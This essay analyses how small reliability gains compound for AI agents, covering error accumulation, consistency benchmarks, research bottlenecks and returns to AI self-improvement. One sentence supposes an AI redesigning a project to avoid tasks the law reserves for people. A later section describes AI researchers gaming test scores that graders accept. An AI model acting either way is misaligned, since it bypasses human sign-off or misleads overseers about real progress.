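When *p* is close to 1, *H* is about 0.693 / (1 − *p*), so *H* is inversely proportional to the error rate. Raising reliability from 99% to 99.1% adds about 8 steps, while going from 99.8% to 99.9% adds 347. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests made of short tasks can make AI progress look slower than it is. METR had found that the length of software task that the best AI agents complete half the time was doubling every seven months. Halving the error rate per step every seven months is enough to produce that doubling, but on a short test it looks like a series of shrinking gains.

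Computing power still has diminishing returns under this formula. If the error per step falls as *C*^(−α), where *C* is computing power, the length of chain an agent can complete grows as *C*^α. With an exponent of 0.05, doubling the length takes about a million times the computing power. Each extra unit of computing power would add more length than the last only if α were greater than 1. If effective compute grew tenfold a year and caused all the progress METR measured, α would be about 0.52. Irreducible error also limits the length, because an agent that cannot avoid failing one step in a thousand has at best a 50% chance of completing 693 steps.

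### How errors build up in language models

Sinha and colleagues tested long chains with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each language model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 95.5% per turn would do about as well. Qwen3-32B started out nearly perfect, so it must have become less accurate as it went on. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink, although the experiment covered at most four sizes in each family.

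The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up a number or add two numbers, but they had trouble keeping track of the total while doing both. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) similarly found that inserting extra blocks of text harmed models' ability to carry a counter forward far more than it harmed their work on the current step.

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. Even when all of those answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the conversation caused part of the drop. Accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more wrong answers. Models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with another error. Very large models coped well with long conversations but still made more errors after earlier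 ones. Models that reason before answering did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

This effect can't explain a model's first mistake in a chain, because until then the model has no mistakes of its own to copy, and Sinha and colleagues counted a task as failed after one mistake. The effect matters in tasks where an agent could still recover, because each error makes recovery less likely. Asking models to recheck their totals gave mixed results, since the checking used up space in the conversation and introduced new mistakes. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly.

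Reasoning before answering helped much more. The researchers also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn and still be right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, those results would imply per-step reliabilities of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. A short test could hardly distinguish these models, although GPT-5 handled lists 18 times as long as Gemini did. Adding numbers is an artificial task, and the researchers consider success at it necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

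Newer models also do worse on longer chains. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests how well models write code for 3D scenes in which each event has to cause the next. GPT-6 Astra's scores on 13-step scenes were about a fifth of its scores on short ones. Its scores fell much less when it worked through Codex CLI, a coding tool, perhaps because such tools let a model run and repair its code.

### When errors come in clusters

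The formula for *H* assumes that errors are independent. Suppose instead that an agent misunderstands one task in ten and gets 10% of the steps wrong in that task, but makes no mistakes in the others. Its average reliability is 99% per step. If its errors were independent, it would finish only 37% of 100-step tasks, but it actually finishes 90% of them, and 90% of 1,000-step tasks too. To improve, it has to misunderstand fewer tasks. Halving its error rate on the misunderstood tasks would hardly help, because it would still fail nearly all of the long ones.

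Measurements of AI agents fall between these two extremes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate fitted METR's data reasonably well. Under that model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew this hypothesis after Gus Hamilton's analysis of the data showed that every model's failure rate declined during a task. If *T* is the length an agent completes half the time, its chance of completing length *t* in Hamilton's model is

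0.5^((*t*/*T*)^*k*)

A constant failure rate means *k* is 1. Hamilton estimates *k* at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table shows the effect for agents with the same *T*.

| Task length | Constant failure rate (*k* = 1) | AI agents (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of *T* | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| *T* | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice *T* | 25% | 35% | 41% |
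| Ten times *T* | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A declining failure rate helps on very long tasks but makes high reliability harder to reach. An agent that completes eight-hour tasks half the time would complete seven-minute tasks 99% of the time if its failure rate were constant. If the rate declined instead, with *k* at 0.6, the agent would reach 99% only on tasks of about 25 seconds. Ord warns that this figure is very uncertain, because another curve fits the data slightly better and gives a figure 20 times as long. It is also unclear why the failure rate declines. Agents may recover from some mistakes, or the tests may mix easy and hard tasks, so that most of the early failures come from the hard ones.

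Checking the work along the way can erase most of a more reliable agent's advantage. Suppose a task has 690 steps, and one agent is 99% reliable per step while another is 99.9% reliable. Without checks, the better agent succeeds about half the time and the other about once in a thousand attempts, so the better one is about 500 times as likely to succeed. Now suppose a test after every 69 steps shows whether that part is right, and the agent can redo it if it's wrong. On average, the less reliable agent finishes after about 1,380 steps and the better one after about 740, so the better agent is less than twice as fast. A small edge in reliability therefore brings a large advantage mainly when mistakes are hard to detect or impossible to undo, as they are in a rocket launch but not in most programming.

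### Right once and right every time

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much a small difference in accuracy grows when a model has to be right every time. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and grouped them into 136 sets of four close variants. They put every question to 18 models six times and calculated how often a model would answer all four variants in a set correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers.

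The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but met the stricter standard for only 86% of groups on average. GPT-6.2 Astra outscored Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 percentage points on single tries (97.8% to 91.2%) and by 29.4 points on the stricter standard (92.4% to 63.0%).

If errors were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra would have given 16 correct answers only 70% of the time, and Opus 5.5 only 23%. Both scored much higher because a model that answers a question correctly once usually does so again. Failing one variant, however, only weakly predicted failing the others. GPT-6.2 Astra answered the same variant correctly four times in a row 97.5% of the time. At that rate, it would pass four independent variants 90.4% of the time, which is close to its actual score. The test therefore behaves more like a chain of four steps than one of 16.

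About half of the models' shortfall came from questions they got wrong on all six tries, which more tries would not fix. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort lowered its score on the stricter measure by 42 points in mathematics and algorithms but by only 3 in vision. Misread images caused 73% of all wrong answers.

These scores don't measure how often models fail at everyday tasks, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. They also don't show that people are more consistent than models. Human testers, working without calculators, answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but the researchers did not test them on repeats or variants.

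### Playing the same opponent many times

A player with a 100-point Elo lead has an expected score of 64%, which means winning 64% of games if there are no draws. That player then wins a majority of 11 games about 83% of the time and a majority of 101 games about 99.8% of the time. The advantage grows because luck largely cancels out over many games, while the difference in skill affects every game.

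When a player's lead is a tenth as large, it takes roughly a hundred times as many games to have the same chance of winning the majority. A 10-point lead gives an expected score of 51.4%, and a player with that lead would need about 1,130 games to have the same 83% chance.

In Gwern's example of a much larger lead, the rating formula gives the 2016 chess engine Komodo an expected score of 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If Komodo won 94% of their games, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Similarly, within a game, repeatedly choosing slightly better moves makes victory almost certain.

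Repetition helps the stronger side only if it can survive its early losses. Suppose two players start with ten coins each and stake one coin a game until one player has all 20. A player who wins 64% of games will end up with all the coins 99.7% of the time. If they staked everything on one game, the chance would be 64%. If they staked one coin a game but the stronger player started with one coin and the weaker with ten, the stronger would take everything 44% of the time. A more intelligent newcomer may therefore lose to an established rival with more money or a larger army, especially if the first defeat is final.

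A contest can give the more capable side a very large advantage over its opponent without increasing the total value, which may even fall. As Grace points out, if every side in a zero-sum contest can invest in getting better, nobody ends up better off. Suppose two companies compete for $100 million in profit and each spends $20 million on better AI. If only one had done so, it might have taken most of the market. When both do, each still gets half, minus the $20 million it spent.

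### Just below a threshold

A mathematician who gets 95% of the way to a proof has not proved the theorem. In a threshold task like this, the last small gain brings all the reward. The Second Thoughts blog post *Intermediate Superintelligence* argues that a modest improvement can turn an impossible task into an easy one, and suggests that this may help explain why GPT-3 easily did things that were completely beyond GPT-2.

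A more capable solver may also find a plan with fewer steps. In a puzzle from the post, two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour each, while a fly travels back and forth between them at 15 miles an hour. The task is to find how far the fly travels before the cyclists meet. A solver can add up an infinite series of ever-shorter flights, or notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. If a plan has twice as many steps and each step takes twice as long, the work takes four times as long. Large projects have many layers of planning, so these factors can multiply several times over.

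Thresholds make it valuable to be first. Suppose two laboratories improve at the same pace, one a month ahead of the other, and each can solve a problem as soon as it reaches the required level. The leader will solve every problem first and may get all the patents and prizes. The world, however, gets each solution only a month earlier than it would have without the leader.

When two laboratories race to solve a problem, a small advantage decides the winner only if luck plays little part. If the problem takes a fixed amount of work, a laboratory that is 10% faster always finishes first. But if each laboratory has a constant daily chance of a breakthrough, and the better one's chance is 10% higher, the better one finishes first only 52% of the time.

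The burst of discoveries after an improvement may not last. Imagine 1,000 unsolved problems spread evenly over the next 100 levels of difficulty. An AI that improves by one level can solve ten more of them, perhaps within weeks, but then has to improve again before it can solve any others. Grace's brief golden age of science ends this way. The solutions stay useful, though, and some may make other problems easier. AI's recent proofs of long-standing conjectures could be a burst of this kind or the start of a steady flow, and we can't tell which from the proofs alone.

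### Small advantages in markets

Gwern argues that a slightly better solution can bring a much greater reward, for example in markets where the winner takes almost everything. Software often works this way because the company with the best program can copy it for every customer at almost no cost. A slightly better program may win nearly all the sales if customers want the same thing, can tell which program is better and can easily switch. Some products also become more useful as more people use them, which can turn a small early lead into a lasting one. But this effect can also protect an older, worse product from a better newcomer.

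A final 2% improvement in a delivery route, which looked almost worthless for a single journey, can matter to a shipping company. Suppose a company earns $100 for deliveries that cost it $97. If better planning cuts its costs by 2%, its profit rises from $3 to $4.94, a 65% increase. The percentage is large because profit is a small difference between two large numbers. Once rivals plan equally well, competition will probably force companies to pass most of the saving on to customers, who will pay about 2% less.

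Gwern next argues that small advantages accumulate. An investor who earns 8% a year instead of 7% and reinvests everything will be 59% richer after 50 years. For a $10 billion fund, one extra percentage point is worth $100 million in the first year alone. But the advantage has to last, and other investors have good reason to discover and copy the successful one's strategy.

Advantages also multiply when success depends on many qualities at once. Gwern suggests that a scientist's output may be roughly the product of motivation, intelligence, creativity and other traits. With eight such factors, a scientist who is 10% better at each produces 2.1 times as much, while one who is 10% better at only one produces 10% more. An AI that greatly surpassed people in reasoning but still had to wait for the same experiments would gain less from this multiplication than one that improved every part of the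 work.

These examples refute the general claim that small improvements bring only small rewards, but Gwern picked them because the rewards are large. Most products are more like Grace's fork, which would sell for about the same price if it were 1% better. Some of the rewards also come largely at competitors' expense, as when a horse wins a race by a fraction of a second or an investor beats the market. But cheaper deliveries create value, and so would driverless cars that avoided more crashes than human drivers by reacting slightly faster. Gwern thinks even a small difference in reaction time might eventually lead governments to ban people from driving.

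## How large could the advantage of a superintelligent AI be?

An AI might outperform people because it reasons better than any person, or because thousands of copies work at once, each thinking faster and remembering more. Arguments about diminishing returns mostly concern the quality of reasoning. Even if the best humans reason nearly as well as is possible, the number and speed of AI workers depend largely on hardware and electricity, and people can keep adding both.

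### Copies, speed and memory

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow with computing power.

| Advantage | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Reading several books in seconds |
| Processing speed | More steps of reasoning in the same time, or many lines of thought at once |
| Working memory and memorisation | Considering far more material together, and memorising large parts of the internet |
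| Independence from particular hardware | Moving to a faster or more efficient computer, perhaps while running |
| Exact copying | Starting, pausing and restoring any number of fully trained workers |
| Sharing of experience | Learning directly from what other copies have recorded |

Each new scientist takes more than twenty years to raise and train, but a company can train an AI once and then run as many copies as its computers can handle. If effective compute grew tenfold a year for a decade, people could run ten billion AIs, more than the number of people alive, for every one they can run today.

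Running more copies of an AI speeds up only the work that can be divided, while making the AI think faster speeds up all of it. Suppose a project takes 1,000 hours of thinking, including 100 hours of steps that each depend on the one before. A thousand copies would need about 101 hours, because they can divide only the other 900 hours among themselves. A single AI that thinks a thousand times as fast would need one hour. An AI that thinks better, rather than faster, might notice that most of the steps are unnecessary.

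More workers cannot always replace a better one. The standard economic model of research adds up everyone's effort, so enough mediocre researchers can match any brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this has the implausible consequence that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Copies of one AI also tend to share its blind spots, so a thousand copies may all make the same mistake. Genewein and colleagues say nobody yet knows how much a group of identical models can gain from working together.

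They still find it hard to believe that millions or billions of human-level AIs, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would fall short of superintelligence. By their definition, a superintelligent AI has to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. A large enough group of AIs might manage that even if none of them reasoned better than a clever person. Chollet could therefore be right about individual minds even if AI as a whole became far more capable than humans.

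Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's co-authors, suspects that models trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but not form new ones, which might stop individual AIs near the human level. For instance, a model trained only on texts from before Newton would probably never arrive at general relativity. But neither would any single person who had read only those texts. It took many people more than two centuries of new mathematics and measurements. The thought experiment shows that people and machines alike need more than old texts to make discoveries.

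### What if research keeps getting harder?

Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Bloom's team found similar declines in research productivity in other fields and concluded that ideas generally get harder to find.

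The chip industry needed decades to find and train those extra people. A company whose researchers were AIs could run 20 times as many within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. If it relied instead on effective compute growing tenfold a year, it could run 18 times as many after about 15 months. With constant spending, effective compute would grow only about 4.5-fold a year, and the same increase would take 23 months.

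This comparison slightly overstates AI's advantage, because difficulty rises with each discovery, not with time. Researchers who work ten times as fast also use up the easy discoveries ten times as fast. If chips went through 22 doublings while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, each doubling took about 14% more researchers than the last. Another 18-fold increase could either keep the old pace going for 22 more doublings or, if the researchers never got in one another's way, complete the next doubling in about a sixteenth of the usual time, but not both.

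The arithmetic also leaves out the time it takes to run experiments and build factories. Genewein and colleagues conclude that the rising difficulty of research may be only a minor obstacle once AI systems can do useful research, but they leave open how much experiments will slow research down.

### Noah Smith's case

In his Noahpinion essay, Smith expects large gains in productivity from AI because it combines something like human intelligence with the ordinary strengths of a computer. His ways around a nearby ceiling don't require machines to be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs.

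His simplest reason is that people can keep building data centres and robots, which he compares to finding a way to make more land in any city. The intelligence is also divisible, since a data centre the size of a football field can control a robot the size of an ant. He expects each person to have a large number of machines at work, as in another industrial revolution, though he doesn't expect output to grow without limit.

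Falling prices could make work that only a few companies can now afford cheap enough for almost anyone, even if the best models never improved again. If the cost of running a fixed AI workload fell fourfold a year, a rate Genewein and colleagues consider conservative, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

Smith's next example is the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for the machines that print advanced computer chips. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. According to Smith, nobody fully knows how Zeiss makes them so smooth, because the skill consists of many small tricks spread among its employees, some of whom don't realise they are using them. Chinese refiners of rare earth metals built up a similar stock of tricks over four decades. With sensors throughout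 a factory, an AI could learn such tricks, suggest small changes and see what worked. Smith imagines any company improving its production process five times as fast as today. Lagging firms would catch up sooner, although the leaders might then have less reason to innovate.

His most speculative suggestion is that economies, plasmas or turbulent air might have "cloud laws", his term for patterns too diffuse for people to grasp, as language does.

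The evidence for these routes is uneven. People are already running more AI workers at lower prices. A factory AI would still have to test its suggestions on real glass or metal, so it might save more time choosing trials than running them. Cloud laws may be harder to find in economics than in language, because language models learned from an enormous number of sentences, while economists have only a few hundred national economies to study, each with only one history. Smith also acknowledges that daily life has changed little so far, employment has not been greatly disrupted, and productivity growth has been decent but unremarkable.

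### A bound on better thinking

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, derives a limit on how much faster one researcher can make discoveries by choosing better what to test. Two researchers face the same pool of hypotheses, a share *q* of which would lead to progress. Each test takes the same time for both. With probability β, a researcher picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise picks one at random. The chance that a test succeeds is therefore

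β + (1 − β) · *q*

and the stronger researcher's advantage in speed is

*M* = [β₁ + (1 − β₁) · *q*] / [β₂ + (1 − β₂) · *q*]

where β₁ belongs to the stronger researcher and β₂ to the weaker one. If half of the hypotheses work, a researcher with a β of 0.9 is only 1.7 times as fast as one with a β of 0.1, because even random picks often succeed. If 5% work, the advantage is 6.2. As *q* approaches zero, random picks almost never succeed, and the advantage approaches β₁/β₂, or 9. It can't go higher, however hard the problem is.

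Luuk then simulated agents that searched rugged landscapes of the type Kauffman studied. The agents could make some discoveries only after others, and most scenarios included many hypotheses that led nowhere. The table shows how many times as fast the agent with a β of 0.9 finished, on average over 100 runs.

| Scenario | Against β = 0.1 (ceiling 9) | Against β = 0.009 (ceiling 100) |
|---|---|---|
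| Most discoveries already made, no added dead ends | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Most discoveries already made, many dead ends | 7.5 | 21.1 |
| Few discoveries made, quick tests | 8.6 | 54.5 |
| The same, with approval delays | 2.8 | 14.2 |
| Few discoveries made, slow tests | 8.9 | 55.4 |
| The same, with approval delays | 5.5 | 31.8 |

The approval delays created a bottleneck that reduced the stronger agent's advantage. When tests were quick, the delays added 41 units of time to the stronger agent's work and 56 to that of the agent with a β of 0.1. Without the delays, the stronger agent had needed only 10.5 units and the weaker one 90.3, so the delays slowed the stronger agent much more in proportion. Slow tests leave the ratio between the agents' times high but make every agent take longer. Even a perfect agent, with a β of 1, took 902 units when each test lasted 100 times as long, compared with 9.4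 when tests were quick.

The ceiling depends almost entirely on the number assigned to the weaker researcher. At 0.1 the ceiling is 9, and at 0.009 it is 100. Luuk also tried 0.0009, which raises it to 1,000. The ceiling is therefore small only if human scientists already choose fairly well, and Luuk labels 0.1 "regular" without deriving it from data about scientists. The formula can't settle how close people are to the limit, because its result depends on what the user assumes about that.

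The model also leaves out much of what a cleverer researcher might do. Both agents choose from the same list, so neither can think of a hypothesis that the other has missed. Each discovery needs its own test, so one experiment can't settle several questions. Luuk accepts that the simulation doesn't capture how better instruments could make later tests much faster. The formula also describes one agent testing one hypothesis at a time, so a thousand copies with a thousand laboratories could easily exceed its ceiling.

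### Can AI choose experiments better than experts?

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured something close to Luuk's β on real research problems. They wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The AI being tested, called the Researcher, could only propose experiments and interpret the results. A separate AI wrote the code and ran the experiments. It was the same in every run, so the Researcher's programming skill made no difference. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip.

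For comparison, the team recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The experts read for 4 to 16 hours to prepare, then worked under the same conditions, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt as the standard.

Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same score as these best attempts with about 2.3 times less experimental computing, though the 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. A run also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The leading models' computing efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

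The quality of the final results grew much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months throughout. We would expect this if scores flatten as experiments accumulate. When each doubling of computing adds the same amount to the score, being 2.3 times as efficient adds only as much as 1.2 doublings. An AI can therefore reach an expert's result with much less computing and still not get far beyond it in the time allowed.

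If efficiency kept doubling every three months, the best model would be ten times as efficient as the experts a little over six months after Opus 5.5. In Luuk's model, even a perfect agent can't be more than ten times as fast as one with a β of 0.1, so a ratio above ten would suggest that 0.1 is too high an estimate for human experts on these tasks. However, the trend covers only a short period, and the tasks favour a machine because feedback is quick and results are easy to check.

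TasteVal also doesn't measure how well a model chooses which problems to work on. Anthropic tests research judgement with TASTE, in which models compare 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5, an older model, agreed with experienced researchers' verdicts 60% of the time, while Anthropic estimates that other human researchers would agree 77% of the time. Guessing would score 50%. A model with better judgement than the experts could lose points for disagreeing with them, but the results give no sign that Fable 5's judgement was better than theirs.

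### The tasks that remain for people

An AI that can do most of a job may still have to wait for people to do the rest. Tadepalli works out how much this limits research. Let α be the share of research tasks that AI can do, and let *L* be the amount of human labour. Let σ measure how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another, from 0 (not at all) towards 1. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output cannot exceed

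*L* / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

If AI can do 90% of the tasks, people can concentrate on the remaining 10% and put ten times as much work into each. As σ approaches 0, every task becomes equally indispensable, so the scarcest work limits output to 10*L*, a tenfold increase. At a σ of 0.5, plentiful AI work on the other tasks partly makes up for the shortage, and the limit rises to 100*L*. Tadepalli's main calculations use a σ of 0.61.

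| Share of tasks AI can do | σ approaching 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2*L* | 4*L* | 5.9*L* |
| 90% | 10*L* | 100*L* | about 370*L* |
| 99% | 100*L* | 10,000*L* | about 134,000*L* |

These limits assume that AI labour is unlimited. With α at 0.9 and σ at 0.5, if there were only 100 times as much AI labour as human labour, output would be about 55*L*, compared with the limit of 100*L*. Adding more AI workers would bring steadily smaller gains, because people would increasingly be the bottleneck.

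Automating more tasks has the opposite pattern. At a σ of 0.5, raising the automated share from 50% to 90% multiplies the limit by 25, and raising it from 90% to 99% multiplies the limit by another 100. An AI that could do nearly everything might therefore look only moderately useful until it learned the last few tasks. Those may also be the hardest to automate, and the law may require people to do some of them, such as signing off a clinical trial. But an AI might redesign a project to avoid a task that only people can do.

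The bound is on the amount of research, not the resulting progress. If ideas get harder to find, a hundred times as much research may bring much less than a hundred times as much progress.

### Can self-improvement outrun shrinking returns?

AI research is a special case, because its results can speed up further research. Let *r* be the number of times capability doubles when cumulative research, meaning all the research done so far, doubles once. Each doubling of capability then requires multiplying cumulative research by 2^(1/*r*), so it takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the doubling before. If AI does all the research and works twice as fast after each doubling, the time per doubling changes by a factor of

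2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

Progress speeds up if *r* is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year and that the amount of hardware stays fixed.

| *r* | Time per doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (about a 1,000-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2.33 | About 3,600 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 54 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years |
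| 1.07 | 0.96 | 8.2 years |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 4.8 years |
| 2.52 | 0.66 | 2.9 years |

If *r* is below 1, progress can't keep accelerating on its own, but the total gain can still be large. At an *r* of 0.7, capability would double five times in about ten years, a 32-fold improvement. Naam assumes that difficulty rises with the square of intelligence. When each AI builds on earlier work, that corresponds to an *r* of 0.5, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

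The history of chips shows that research can get much harder while *r* stays high. An 18-fold increase in researchers is about 4.2 doublings. If it sustained 22 doublings of chip performance, *r* was about 5, meaning that each doubling of research produced about five doublings of performance on average, even though each researcher achieved far less than in the 1970s. Chips did not improve explosively because designing and building each generation still required human labour and new factories.

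### What is *r* for AI?

Tadepalli estimates that *r* is 1.07 for the efficiency of AI, which is how much research a given amount of computing power can do on tasks AI has already mastered. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year while the number of researchers at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold, and *r* is the ratio of the two growth rates on a logarithmic scale. The 95% interval runs from 0.45, at which ten doublings would take 3,600 years, to 2.52, at which they would take three years (see the table).

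Tadepalli collects other, similar estimates, with central values of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a range of 1 to 4. Most of these estimates have ranges that include values both above and below 1.

The estimate of efficiency growth is the weakest part of the calculation. One of Tadepalli's sources puts the growth at 3.2-fold a year, which would make *r* about 1.4. Another counts only improvements that work equally well for small and large models, and finds growth of 9% a year, which would make *r* about 0.1. The data on efficiency and on staff also come from different periods.

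In Tadepalli's model, efficiency alone would not be enough, because people would still have to do the tasks that AI couldn't, and this would hold up progress. AI also has to take over those tasks fast enough. Tadepalli estimates this from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and gets a corresponding return of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Taking over tasks would not be enough on its own either, because the same computers would have to cover more tasks. In 200,000 simulations that varied all the inputs, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

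The model omits the computing power that experiments need, which could be a serious bottleneck, and the possibility that AI becomes much better than people at choosing experiments. TasteVal concerns both, since better choices produce more progress from the same computing power. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model, the estimated chance of a runaway acceleration from better research choices alone rose from 51% to 88%. They call this substitution naive. It assumes that a trend less than a year old will continue and that eight tasks on a single chip represent research at the leading laboratories.

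Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that recent economic models mostly describe growing efficiency, and suggests "labour explosion" as a more accurate name for the result. The models show how the number of human-level AI researchers might multiply, but not how much better than a human each one could think. Ord considers them something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on raising its intelligence.

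### Thorstad's doubts and the length of the loop

An *r* above 1 today would not guarantee an explosion, because *r* may fall as researchers use up the best ideas. Suppose it starts at 1.4 and drops by 0.1 with every doubling of capability. After five doublings, when capability had grown 32-fold, *r* would be below 1 and progress would start to slow. Thorstad's scepticism applies here, and Genewein and colleagues cite him when they call sustained hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, "a strong assumption". They add that such growth in natural systems usually slows long before it reaches the infinite values in the equations. This doubt is stronger against predictions of unlimited growth than against a 32-fold or 1,000-fold gain, which needs only a limited number of successful rounds of improvement.

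The speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled about every two minutes. Its growth depended on a small share of neutrons that appeared only after a delay. With the same multiplication from the immediate neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. The paper uses the reactor to distinguish an "intelligence fizzle", in which each improvement leads to less than one further improvement of the same size, from slow "combustion" and an explosion.

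Ord calls the time for one round of improvement the generation time. He proves that, however large each improvement is, capability can't become infinite by a particular date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Rising growth rates aren't enough evidence that this will happen, because capability could grow by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on forever without becoming infinite on any date.

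Rewriting the instructions that guide a model can take seconds, but training a new model takes months, and replacing the machines that make chips takes decades. Ord thinks it very unlikely that all the important rounds of improvement can become arbitrarily short. Suppose *r* is 1.4, each doubling of capability takes one round, and no round can take less than a month. If the first round took a year, rounds would reach the one-month minimum after about 13 doublings, in just over five years. Growth would then stop accelerating, but capability would still double every month, or grow 4,096-fold in a year, until something else stopped it. A minimum round length therefore prevents capability from becoming infinite in a finite time, but the advantage could still be large.

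### Where would self-improvement stop?

Ord expects growth to speed up as AI takes over research, continue at a steady machine pace for a while and then level off. He lists six kinds of ceiling at which growth could level off.

| Ceiling | Why improvement would stop there |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even an ideal reasoner needs experiments, can lose an unbalanced game and can't predict everything |
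| Available resources | The solar system has one star, and expanding beyond it would be slow |
| The type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows |
| The type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may make poor use of its computing power |
| Training data | Much knowledge about the world exists in no form that an AI could learn from |
| The starting AI | Its own weaknesses may prevent it from finding the next improvement |

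These ceilings could differ greatly. An AI that had made neural networks as good as they can be might still be much less intelligent than some other kind of machine. Two AIs that improved themselves from different starting points might also stop at different levels. Ord therefore warns against assuming that an intelligence explosion must end in perfect rationality.

A measure of capability can also grow to infinity without the AI becoming infinitely capable. As an AI's reliability approaches 100%, the average time between its mistakes grows without limit. At 100%, it would do the tested tasks perfectly, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

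Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that training data could be the first ceiling AI reaches. AI gets good at what it can practise, Reed says, and a data centre full of AI researchers would have no way to practise running a large company or judging which drone design would help an army most. The internet holds the finished product of a programmer's work, but for most jobs it holds only descriptions and advice, so even a model that learned more from each example would have no examples to learn from. A model can write well about the card game Dominion, for example, without playing it well.

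Reed also doubts that simulations could replace contact with the world, since they would have to include customers' preferences that nobody knows until the customers act. Without that contact, the AI researchers would improve their test scores and might mistake that for progress. Reed cites a programming benchmark on which human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that an automatic grader accepts.

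Reed presents the argument as partly a guess, and it would fail if skills learned in programming and research carried over to other work better than they have so far. People can learn an unfamiliar job quickly, but Reed replies that AI researchers would need a varied set of real problems to tell whether they had built a machine that learns this well. If Reed is right, a laboratory could not privately turn better AI research into superiority at everything within a few months. It would first have to put its systems to work in many businesses, where each copy could pass on what it learned to all the others.
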